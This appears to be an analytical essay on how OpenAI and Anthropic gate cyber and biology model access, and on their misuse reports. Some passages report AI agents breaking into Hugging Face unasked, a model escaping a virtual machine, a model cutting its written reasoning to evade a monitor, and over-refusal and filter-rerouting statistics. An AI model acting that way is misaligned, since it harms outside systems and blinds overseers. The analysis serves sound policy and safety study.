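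OpenAI illustrated the access levels in May with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit and offered to scan for affected versions instead. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote an exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to use it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the live test, although the user's request named a target without including any evidence of permission to attack it. OpenAI may hold such evidence in the customer's file.

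OpenAI has also changed what it blocks for trusted users. In May, it listed credential theft among the activities it would keep blocking for them. In August, it presented GPT-5.6-Cyber as an improvement over three other setups because the model would write a tool that decrypts a browser's stored cookies, which the others refused to do. Cookies can let someone into another person's accounts without a password. Professional testers have legitimate uses for such a tool, but anyone relying on the May list would have expected a refusal.

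### The case for many users and the case for few

OpenAI stated three principles for the program in April:

- Democratized access. Make the tools as widely available as possible while preventing misuse, and decide who gets them by objective criteria, such as identity checks, that OpenAI can increasingly automate.
- Iterative deployment. Release models carefully, learn from how people use them, and update both the models and the safeguards.
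- Ecosystem resilience. Support defenders with grants, contributions to open-source security, and tools that find and patch flaws.

Anthropic started from the other end with Glasswing, which had invited only about 200 organizations by June.

The best argument for broad access is that much of the world's software doesn't come from a large supplier. A hospital's booking system or a town's payment site may run on code that only its own staff can inspect, so patches from Apple or Microsoft won't fix it. Those staff also can't spend two months lobbying an AI developer for an invitation, but objective criteria at least give them a way to apply.

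The best argument for narrow access is that every added user is a possible leak. If each account has a 0.1% chance per year of being stolen or misused, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft or misuse in a year is 18% with 200 accounts and over 99% with 5,000. Each of the 5,000 accounts would have to be 25 times safer to bring the chance back to 18%. A short list can also provide much of the defensive benefit if it includes the suppliers whose patches protect everyone else.

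These invented numbers make the short list look slightly better than it should, because one partner company may give access to hundreds of employees. Contractors at Anthropic's vendors used Mythos Preview without permission, which shows that a model can also leak through people who aren't on the list. A developer can at least close a stolen account once it notices the theft.

The harm done when access reaches the wrong person depends on what that access allows, so the number of users should differ by access level. A dishonest user gains little from a model that reviews code and tests patches, even if thousands of people can use it, but could do great damage with one that builds complete attacks on hardened systems. Both companies now roughly follow this approach, with several levels of access.

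### How broad the access is in practice

In April, OpenAI said it was expanding trusted access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams. That is an enrollment goal, and it is weak evidence of who got the strongest tools. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 organizations, including eight large financial companies, such as Citi and Goldman Sachs, along with Cisco, Oracle and NVIDIA. Few of them are the under-resourced defenders OpenAI cites to justify the program.

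OpenAI has sometimes restricted access to its most permissive models more tightly than Anthropic has. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, only about 30 partners could use the new version, CyberMaterial reported. The update raised the model's score on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests reproducing known flaws, from 81.8% to 85.6%.

OpenAI has since narrowed what individual researchers can apply for. In August, it offered both Blue and Red to "approved individuals and organizations". By late November, individuals could apply only for Blue, though a few had Red as an exception. Blue alone doesn't relax the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, and it relaxes those on GPT-6 Astra only for users who belong to an organization with Red access. An independent researcher who applies today therefore gets fewer refusals only on older or smaller models such as GPT-6 Sol, and the 92% in the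 Astra system card is for a setup this person can't use.

This may well be the right decision for models with Critical abilities, but it means that OpenAI offers broad access only to an earlier level of capability and reserves the current level for a selected group of businesses. In April the company objected to anyone centrally deciding who may defend themselves, but it now makes that decision itself for its best cyber models. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval even for customers who already have Red.

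Funding could also widen access. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support for organizations that protect essential services, a hundred times the $10 million in credits that came with the February launch.

### What defenders have fixed

OpenAI's largest count of fixed vulnerabilities comes from Codex Security, which grew out of Aardvark. The tool identifies how someone might attack a particular codebase, tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes patches for people to review. In December 2025, OpenAI reported only that Aardvark had found some new vulnerabilities. In April 2026, the company wrote that Codex Security had "contributed to over 3,000 critical and high fixed vulnerabilities" since its recent launch.

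OpenAI didn't list the flaws, say who rated their severity or explain what "contributed to" covers, which could mean anything from writing the patch to confirming a problem the owner already knew about. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* repeats the figure without adding a source, so it isn't independent confirmation. The figure is also weak evidence about trusted access, because Codex Security is a separate product that scans a customer's own code.

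Patch the Planet, a program OpenAI started in June with the security firm Trail of Bits, offers much better records. Trail of Bits assigned its whole research organization to the initial effort. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that engineers first ask maintainers what help they want, then search for flaws with GPT-5.5-Cyber and other tools, check every finding by hand and write patches. OpenAI acknowledges that people have to do the checking because frontier models produce "a high volume of false positives".

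After the first week, Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects. By early November, the public dashboard in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* covered 72 codebases:

| Stage | Number | Share of reported issues |
|---|---|---|
| Issues reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| Patches written | 679 | 33% |
| Patches accepted by maintainers | 472 | 23% |

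Maintainers had accepted 70% of the engineers' patches, and the other 30% were still open. Most of the backlog consisted of 1,376 issues that had no patch yet. Writing good patches took longer than finding issues, even with a strong model and paid experts.

In Anthropic's open-source scan, maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws by November 2, about half of Patch the Planet's 23%. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because Trail of Bits counts "issues", which may include ordinary bugs. Still, one would expect Patch the Planet's rate to be higher, because its engineers provide patches, while Anthropic's reports leave more of the work to volunteers.

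The maintainers' comments on the dashboard are unusually specific for testimonials. One maintainer wrote that the team found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, although professionals had audited the project the year before and many people had since scanned it with AI. Another mentioned old flaws in obscure parts of the code that several audits and a large AI search had missed. Both comments are relevant to whether the flaws would have been found anyway, which most developers' evidence doesn't cover. But the comments are anonymous, and Trail of Bits, which chose them, had received credits from OpenAI's grant program.

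Patch the Planet is good evidence that restricted models help experts who have time to use them. It is weaker evidence for broad access, because a few specialist firms do most of the work, and OpenAI could reach them through a short list of partners. To defend its first principle, OpenAI would have to show what the thousands of individually verified users fixed.

OpenAI's own staff produced one result that comes close to a prevented attack. While testing how dangerous GPT-5.5 was, they found a flaw in Firefox, which Mozilla patched two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers break into fully updated software. According to OpenAI, the patch led five of the six registered Firefox entries to withdraw, and nobody demonstrated a Firefox exploit at the event. If the patch is why they withdrew, skilled people already had attacks that relied on the flaw, and fixing it removed a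 real danger. Outsiders can check this account by looking up the vulnerability record and the contest results, and by asking the contestants. However, the result did not depend on giving anyone outside OpenAI access to the model.

### The counts that are missing

OpenAI has published rules but hardly any results to support the other half of its argument, that checks keep attackers out. The posts that introduced Trusted Access, GPT-5.4-Cyber, GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber don't include the number of applicants it rejected, the number of verified accounts it suspended or any misuse it caught on those accounts.

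Without these figures, readers can't distinguish a strict program from a lax one. If OpenAI approved 98% of applicants, the identity check would mostly deter people who don't want to give their name. If it approved 30%, it would probably turn away many genuine defenders. Publishing the rates of confirmed misuse per thousand verified accounts and per thousand ordinary accounts would show whether vetting selects safer users, while revealing very little to attackers.

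OpenAI has been more open about refusals. It reported in August that GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of the requests in a test of advanced security work, even though this was its most permissive model and only vetted users had access. Security researchers had complained of persistent refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the requests. OpenAI wrote the test, so real defenders could encounter wrongful refusals more or less often than these results suggest. A high completion rate also isn't necessarily good, because an ideal model would refuse every request from an impostor and the test doesn't include any impostors.

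### When the supplier's own agents break in

Vetting protects against dishonest users, but in 2026 OpenAI also had to deal with its own AI agents attacking outside systems without anyone asking them to. The agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and the incident exposed weaknesses in how OpenAI secured its training and testing.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) points out that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber while it was still investigating the breach. The company said the model had played no part in it. OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment", but argued that defenders' need for them justified going ahead. It promised to improve monitoring in the following weeks and publish a system card later, so customers got the model before they could read a full account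 of its risks.

OpenAI's precautions were uneven too. It required hardware keys, which stop a thief from taking over an account. But it only "strongly" encouraged customers to use a mode that reviews an agent's risky actions before they happen, which is the measure that would help if the agent itself went too far. It also advised them to run the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Trail of Bits later asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine, a simulated computer used to contain agents, and it got out three times.

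This changes the comparison between broad and narrow access. In the earlier example, each account carried a small chance of theft or misuse. An honest customer with a careless setup could also cause an accident. The small organizations that broad access is supposed to help are the least likely to have staff who can contain such an agent.

OpenAI responded with concrete measures. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules, and it required alignment tests before staff could use the model. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also began monitoring outside customers' agents for unauthorized actions, though the system can't automatically pause agents that use some types of connection.

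The Astra system card also reports a less comforting result. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy and told it that a monitor was reading only its written reasoning, the model wrote much less reasoning and the monitor missed more of the attacks. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack.

The breach affects how far to trust claims that outsiders can't check, above all OpenAI's judgment that its safeguards are good enough for the next, more capable model. It doesn't cast doubt on the 472 accepted patches. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from November, presents the new model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, whereas the launch of GPT-5.6-Cyber three months earlier had emphasized how rarely that model refused.

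## Reading reports of disrupted misuse as an argument for closed deployment

OpenAI publishes hardly any figures on misuse by the defenders it has verified. But like Anthropic and Google, it regularly reports on spies, criminals and propagandists it has caught using its models. These threat-intelligence reports are the main public evidence for closed deployment. They show that monitoring catches some serious abuse, but they don't show how much it misses.

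### How a case gets into a report

The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September report, mostly went through the same steps:

1. Automated systems or investigators notice suspicious use of Claude, or an outsider sends a tip.
2. Staff examine the account and compare what they find with public records and other companies' data.
3. Anthropic bans the accounts.
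4. It builds detectors for the same behavior and shares indicators, such as the attackers' domain names and internet addresses, with other companies. Where appropriate, it also informs authorities and victims.

In one case, about 70 supposedly independent news sites shared a hosting setup, which investigators traced to a single Claude account and a French advertising agency. Another case, about Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic, began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

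The report covers cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so readers can't use them to estimate, for example, what share of abusers work for governments. The only case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model was one of distillation.

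### What hosting a model makes possible

A developer that hosts its model can see abuse, stop it, warn others and improve the safeguards for all users at once. It can do none of this for downloaded copies.

Hosting a model can also let its developer detect an operation early. Anthropic points out that a social media company usually sees propaganda only after it starts to circulate, while an AI developer may see people planning the campaign and writing the material.

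OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI had an unusually good view of misuse. A Russian group was running a fake research center in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the group mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. OpenAI could therefore read the operators' own account of their work, which they would never have posted in public. It would not have seen those reports if the group had used a downloaded model.

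Investigating a small lead can also uncover a larger campaign. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an OpenAI investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts led to a fake think tank, copied academic papers and an index that rated countries' "sovereignty" in Russia's favor.

Google has had similar successes. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group used Gemini to design a system for automated break-ins but never got beyond trying to build it, and that Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

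All of this is an argument for closed deployment over open weights, but it doesn't show that offering a hosted model is safer than keeping it inside the company. In the earlier formula, monitoring can reduce the help attackers get from a release, but they would get no help from that model if the developer never released it.

### The espionage report of November 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) combines the case for monitoring with a claim about defensive benefits. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The attackers had told Claude it was helping a security company with defensive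 tests.

Anthropic argued that defenders need the same abilities the attackers had misused, and said its own investigators had used Claude to analyze the large amount of data from the case. That use was defensive, but like most of Google's fixes, it didn't require giving anyone outside the company access to the model.

Security researchers soon objected that the report contained little technical detail. It had no indicators that other organizations could search for in their own networks, and outsiders couldn't check how much of the work Claude had done. Critics also pointed out that the attackers had relied mostly on ordinary, freely available tools, which existing defenses might well catch. Anthropic corrected its claim that the attackers made thousands of requests per second, saying instead that they made thousands of requests, often several per second.

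The critics were right about the indicators. A list of the attackers' internet addresses mostly helps defenders, unlike the details of an unpatched flaw. Anthropic included such lists for several groups in its September 2026 report, so it can evidently publish them in at least some cases.

Outsiders can also check parts of the later report against other sources. Microsoft independently described one Russian group's methods in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. Microsoft's account is close to a public record on the scale of evidence used earlier. It confirms that the attacks happened, but Claude's part in them is visible only in Anthropic's logs. An independent investigator could check a few cases, as with Google's SQLite claim.

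In September 2026, Anthropic described the group behind the 2025 campaign as "suspected" of being state-sponsored, which is more cautious than the original report's summary. Anthropic didn't explain the change, which may be only stylistic.

Google's later findings support Anthropic's warning about where attacks were heading, though they can't confirm the 80 to 90% figure for 2025. In September 2026, Google said it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks against real targets. Two months later, it said this had changed in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that both government-backed hackers and criminals were using systems of several AI agents.

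Google also had a commercial reason to emphasize the danger, though that doesn't make the warning wrong. It presented its new security product, which includes Gemini and CodeMender, as the answer to these attacks (Mancini, 2026, *Google*).

### How Anthropic measures the help attackers got

Anthropic tries to measure "uplift", which it defines as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than they would have without it. It looks at speed, scale and depth. The table below gives examples from its September report, and the last column lists what a reader would need to measure the uplift in each.

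| Measure | What attackers did with Claude | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Went from one stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours | The time similar break-ins took the same group without AI |
| Scale | A lone hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets | The number of targets such a person could reach without AI |
| Depth | A group's automated search produced over a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month | The number its members found by hand |

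Anthropic concluded that AI had helped with every part of an attack, from choosing a way in to sorting the stolen data. The methods were mostly familiar, but Anthropic wrote that individuals could now use them in campaigns that a year earlier would have needed many skilled people. As a result, investigators can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack comes from a government.

These are informed judgments by people who saw the logs, but in the cyber cases Anthropic didn't measure what comparable attackers achieved without AI. It may be able to make a rough comparison for one criminal group, which broke into hotel-booking and financial companies before attacking about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. If the group did any of the earlier work without AI, Anthropic could compare the group's pace with and without it.

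Anthropic also cautioned against using autonomy to measure harm. People directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, and they still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results.

Even a perfect measurement of uplift would not settle the argument about closed deployment. If Claude made an attacker five times faster than they would be without AI, but a free model would have made them four times faster, most of the uplift would have been available anyway. A large uplift also means the released model helped attackers a lot, which is a reason against releasing the model as well as a reason to monitor it.

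### Disruption often comes after the damage

Anthropic wrote that it disrupted the activity in every case, but it often did so after attackers had caused serious harm. A ban can prevent further theft, but it can't recover data that attackers have already taken. One group of criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. The Russian espionage group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African agency.

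Attackers can also use stolen API keys, which give them free computing power and make their activity look like another customer's. Criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, and the hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Hosting still helped, because a stolen key can be cancelled, unlike a downloaded copy of a model. But for weeks neither the keys' owners nor Anthropic stopped the attacks.

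Influence operations are harder to judge because many of them would have failed anyway. Anthropic rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories and starts with content that stays in one community on one platform. The network of 70 news sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages but was rated only Category Two and showed little sign of real readers. Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could build an audience. That may be true, but the network might not have attracted many readers even if it had kept publishing.

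A high rating doesn't prove prevention either. OpenAI put the fake research center in Category Five, the highest rating it had given to any operation it disrupted. The rating shows that OpenAI caught an important operation, but also that the operation had spread widely before the ban. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), much of the center's published material was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know they worked for Russians. They could continue without ChatGPT, so exposing the center probably did more to stop it than closing the accounts.

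In May 2026, Google came closer to claiming that it had prevented harm. It had found attackers with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and it believed they had developed the exploit with AI and planned to use it widely. Google wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" that use. The wording is suitably cautious, but readers still don't know how many victims there would have been.

### Fifty bans and an unknown number of abusers

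Suppose two developers each report that they banned 50 people for serious misuse. The numbers are invented.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| People abusing the model | 56 | 1,000 |
| People banned | 50 | 50 |
| Share caught | About 90% | 5% |
| Abusers still active | 6 | 950 |

Both developers could publish the same report, with equally impressive cases. If developer B doubled its bans to 100 the next year, readers still couldn't tell whether it had become better at catching abuse or had twice as many abusers.

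It also matters whether a developer counts people or accounts. A man in Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts, so 50 banned accounts might belong to only two people like him.

Large samples don't correct for selection bias. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarizes a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. The study's 13,873 observations of malicious activity all came from people Anthropic had caught. If Anthropic detects malware more reliably than, say, research on a target's employees, malware writers will be overrepresented among the banned accounts.

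Developers could estimate how much misuse they miss in at least two ways. They could hire testers to imitate abusers through ordinary accounts, without warning the monitoring team, and publish the share of testers the team caught. They could also start with evidence from victims. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws partly on the work of Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, so the report's evidence doesn't come only from Gemini accounts.

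Suppose investigators find 20 break-ins in which the attackers used a particular model, and the developer had already banned the attackers in 4 of them. That suggests the developer catches about 20% of abusers, so if it banned 50 in total, there were probably around 250. The true share is likely to be lower than 20%, because careless attackers are easier for both the developer and the investigators to catch. But readers would learn more from even a rough figure than from another case study.

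### Where abusers go after a ban

A ban protects people only if losing the model makes the abuser less effective. OpenAI has repeatedly found people using several models for the same operation. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. The February 2026 report of the same title also says that abusers may use different models for different parts of their work.

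Some attackers have moved to models that developers cannot monitor. Google saw suspected activity by a Chinese-linked group that ran open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, where the developers of commercial models could not see its requests.

Other attackers work hard to use hosted models, even though free ones exist. Criminals trade stolen access to Claude, and the group that attacked thirty AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to get an unreleased Claude model, without success. Google's February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that some underground AI services that advertised their own models actually relied on commercial ones. The popularity of stolen access is some of the best evidence that losing access hinders attackers, but it doesn't prove that hosted models are better for them, because stolen access also saves money and provides cover.

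Distillation blurs the line between closed and open models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused several Chinese AI developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. Both developers release models with open weights. If a developer trains such a model on Claude's answers, the model gains some of Claude's abilities, and Anthropic can't monitor how people use them.

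### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights can accept that monitoring catches criminals. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in 2024 that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep smaller attackers in check. This argument is most convincing where defenders can quickly turn computing power into protection, and less convincing for a clinic whose software nobody patches, even if the government has far more computing power than the attackers.

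Monitoring also affects honest users. The developer has to process their conversations and sometimes have staff read them, which may be unacceptable to a hospital with patient records or a security team with confidential code. People who run a model themselves can keep that information private. They also don't need the developer's permission to keep using the model, unlike the defenders who lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

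Open weights also let outside researchers study a model, including how easily someone can remove its safeguards, without asking its developer. With a hosted model, the developer decides how much of this research is possible.

Some threat intelligence does not depend on hosting the model. Google's November *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Gemini. Investigators can learn how attackers use downloaded models by studying break-ins, and can then warn others, though usually later than a developer that sees the attack being prepared.

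The choice therefore depends heavily on how far a model is ahead of the free alternatives. If it is much better at attacks, a ban deprives the attacker of a valuable tool, and publishing the weights would permanently give up the ability to do this. If free models have caught up, a banned attacker loses little more than the time it takes to set up a replacement. Honest users give up the same privacy in both cases.

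## Judging biodefense as a reason for release and access

A developer that cites biodefense as a reason to release a model, or to give some people fuller access, has to explain how faster work on a computer would lead to protection for people. A maintainer can sometimes patch a software flaw on the day someone reports it, as SQLite's developers did with Big Sleep's first discovery, but vaccines take far longer. The first COVID-19 vaccine to pass a large trial won emergency approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and that was exceptionally fast.

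### Why a head start is worth less in biology

OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan for using AI against biological threats, notes that "biology is physical". Progress depends on laboratories, materials, factories and clinics, and a model speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a vaccine takes 300 days to develop, test and produce, and 60 of those days go to design and data analysis. A model that does those two jobs ten times faster saves 54 days but doesn't shorten the other 240.

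One of Anthropic's best biological results comes from the design stage, and it is much better evidence than a testimonial. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 chosen targets. When two outside organizations tested the designs, nearly half worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15%.

One target was a protein of the Nipah virus, which can kill people. Mythos 5.1's designs attached about ten times more strongly than the best competition entries aimed at the same site, but according to a footnote, an entry aimed at a different part of the virus was about as good as the model's best. Attaching to a virus also doesn't prove that a protein stops infection, and Anthropic describes such designs as the first step in developing many drugs.

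Attackers face physical obstacles too. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that a non-expert would probably need weeks or months of guidance to make a biological weapon. But an attacker needs only one agent that spreads by itself, while defenders need a product that is safe for millions of people and often don't know which pathogen to prepare for. Anthropic concluded that for novel weapons, unlike in cybersecurity, it is "hard to envision" AI-assisted countermeasures outweighing AI-assisted risks. This conclusion comes close to rejecting the hardening argument for such weapons.

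Better masks, cleaner indoor air and early-warning systems work against many diseases, so people can put them in place before an outbreak, without knowing which pathogen will cause it. Screening DNA orders for dangerous requests may benefit fastest from a head start, because a software update can reach the companies that make DNA much sooner than a vaccine can reach the public. A developer that wants to make a hardening argument in biology would do best to start with screening.

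### How developers used the benefit in each decision

OpenAI and Anthropic have cited medicine and biodefense for several purposes, and only some of them concern release.

| Decision | How the developer used the benefit |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025: stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 | To justify exempting vetted users from the filters |
| OpenAI, June 2025: plans for models with "High" biological capability | As background to release, and to justify fuller access for vetted institutions |
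| Anthropic, February 2026: no filters aimed at all uses relevant to novel weapons | To question whether wider filters would be worth their cost |
| OpenAI, May 2026: Rosalind Biodefense | To justify access for vetted defenders |
| Anthropic, June 2026: general release of Claude Fable 5 | Gave up most of the biological benefit so that people could use the model for other work |
| Anthropic, from June 2026: Claude Mythos 5 and its successors | To justify relaxed filters for vetted life scientists |

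Anthropic's May 2025 decision followed tests of how much Claude helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon. In one trial, participants had two days to write a plan. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. That is 2.53 times as high, just below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. Every participant still made mistakes that would have ruined the plan, but Anthropic was no longer comfortable ruling out that the model needed stronger protection. It added filters that block dangerous answers about biology and chemistry as the model writes them.

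Because the filters also block some legitimate work, Anthropic had planned since October 2024 to vary its safeguards for partners based on how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their intended use was. By February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the filters, and a few hundred other people also had exemptions. Anthropic was also willing to offer unfiltered models on classified government networks to anyone with the right security clearance.

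These exemptions depend on "legitimate business needs", so a company that develops ordinary medicines can qualify without doing any biodefense work. The case for them is therefore mainly an offset argument. Anthropic had already listed the abuse of exemptions as one way to get around its protections in its May 2025 safeguards report.

OpenAI's release test depended on safeguards and did not include the defensive benefit. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) defined a "High" model in biology as one that could meaningfully help people with basic training create biological or chemical threats. It mentioned better vaccines and new drugs as reasons to develop AI, not to release it. For vetted institutions, however, OpenAI planned access to "maximally helpful models", partly so that those institutions could develop diagnostics and countermeasures.

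The benefit influenced safeguards most in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had not extended its strong filters to all the uses that might help someone create a novel weapon. It rated that risk as low because its models weren't capable enough, but warned that wider filters could have "serious costs to society" by slowing research. It wasn't sure that any way of making the risk very low would pass a cost-benefit test. The expected benefits of medical research counted against stronger safeguards on models the public could already use, but Anthropic didn't estimate their size.

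### Fable 5 and the threshold that changed

By June 2026, Anthropic could no longer justify release by arguing that its model's capabilities were weak. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published two months after the release, states that the model could give a malicious actor significant help that was not available anywhere else, which rules out the usual marginal-risk argument that a model adds little to what people can already get elsewhere.

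When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic said that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The argument for releasing Fable 5 therefore relied on its usefulness in other fields, because the biological benefits were postponed.

Two weeks before the release, Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from AI that can "significantly help" the relevant attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that, according to the August Risk Report, Anthropic's models may give such attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The models might well have met the old threshold.

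Anthropic said the revision matched the real threat more closely, which may be true, since a model that can replace a missing expert is a serious danger. thezvi called this a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring other ways a model could help. Anthropic was cautious at launch, applying much broader filters than it had in February, but readers can't attribute that caution to the threshold.

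### What the access programs have shown

OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense on May 29, 2026, and offered vetted researchers and government agencies its strongest biology model for free, the Miami Herald reported. The model, GPT-Rosalind, is designed for life sciences research. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names several early partners:

- Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders by what a sequence does and hopes to catch dangerous designs that are new
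- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which combines AI, simulation and laboratory tests to develop medical countermeasures
- Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which plans to use the model to screen altered enzymes
- the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which wants to speed up vaccine development

These organizations are relevant, and at least two can test a model's suggestions in a laboratory. But Fourth Eon is "excited to test" the model, Livermore is "examining" how AI can help, and the Applied Physics Laboratory "intends to integrate" it, which is all one could expect at launch. These statements are evidence that serious defenders want access, but they don't show that the model has made anyone safer.

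OpenAI's June plan sets a better standard. In it, the company promises to measure both where models increase the risk of misuse and where they help experts defend against it, and to distinguish promising demonstrations from "validated progress". But the plan doesn't specify a starting point, a target or a date, so nobody could use it to show that the program had failed.

Anthropic opened its program for biologists more slowly. In June, only Glasswing participants and selected biology researchers could use Mythos 5, according to HLTH (2026). In September, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it runs with the US government, but didn't say how many. Researchers can now apply for access to the biology capabilities of Mythos 5.2. So for at least three months after Fable 5's release, most professional biologists could not use the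 new model's full biology capabilities.

### What the filters cost researchers

The filters respond to real attempts at misuse. According to WDBO, a Florida radio station, Anthropic's September threat-intelligence report describes people who tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. One request was for help making a virus more harmful.

Innocent research can look very similar to an attacker's work. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from a component of snake venom. Filters that block virology and toxicology therefore block some biodefense researchers along with potential attackers.

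Fable 5 quickly drew a backlash from AI researchers because it rerouted questions to a weaker model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. In August, Anthropic narrowed the filters and reported about 85% fewer of these switches on biology questions.

The figure shows how broad the original filters were, but it is weak evidence of how much they hindered research. Patients, students and clinicians got most of the improvement, while virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic also described the 85% differently in September, as a reduction for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, which are a narrower group than all biology questions.

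Researchers whose requests are blocked still get an answer from another strong model, so they lose only the difference between the two models. That difference may be very small for someone who wants a summary of published papers, but it could be large for someone who designs proteins. Anthropic could measure the loss by giving both models the same research tasks under supervision and having outside laboratories test the results. The share of researchers who apply for access and get it, and how long they wait, would show how much of the loss the verification program removes.

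Without such figures, claims about the cost are as hard to judge as claims about the benefit. Anthropic's February warning about "serious costs to society" is plausible, but it is an assertion.

### Comparing estimated harm with estimated benefit

In its August Risk Report, as thezvi summarizes it, Anthropic made a rough estimate that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage each year. In February, Anthropic cited an estimate that the pandemic cost $13.8 trillion in lost output, 1% of which is $138 billion.

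For novel weapons, Anthropic gave a range for each of three steps. The last row multiplies them.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A particular group or state makes a well-resourced attempt | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19 | 1% | 10% |
| Someone releases it within a decade, deliberately or by accident | 5% | 20% |
| All three | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |

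Anthropic's overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Assuming ten potential attackers gives exactly that range. If the damage were ten times that of COVID-19, the expected cost would be about $0.7 billion to $280 billion a year. The high figure is 400 times the low one, so the estimate can't settle a release decision, but it shows which assumptions matter.

thezvi considers even the high end too low. He points out that Anthropic itself thinks secret weapons programs probably exist, which makes a 1 to 10% chance of an attempt look small, at least for large states. He also finds the estimated chance of release far too low, especially for accidents. And the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps, so it can't stay fixed as models improve. One could reply that an attempt to create something unprecedented is rarer than an ordinary weapons program. Still, he is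 right that people who are this uncertain shouldn't treat 1 in 50 as a ceiling.

Neither company appears to have published a comparable estimate for biodefense. OpenAI's plan contains no figure for lives saved, days gained or damage avoided. thezvi's summary of the benefits in Anthropic's August report includes no biodefense result. Anthropic had a rough estimate of biological harm, but none of biological protection, when it concluded that its work as a whole passes a cost-benefit test.

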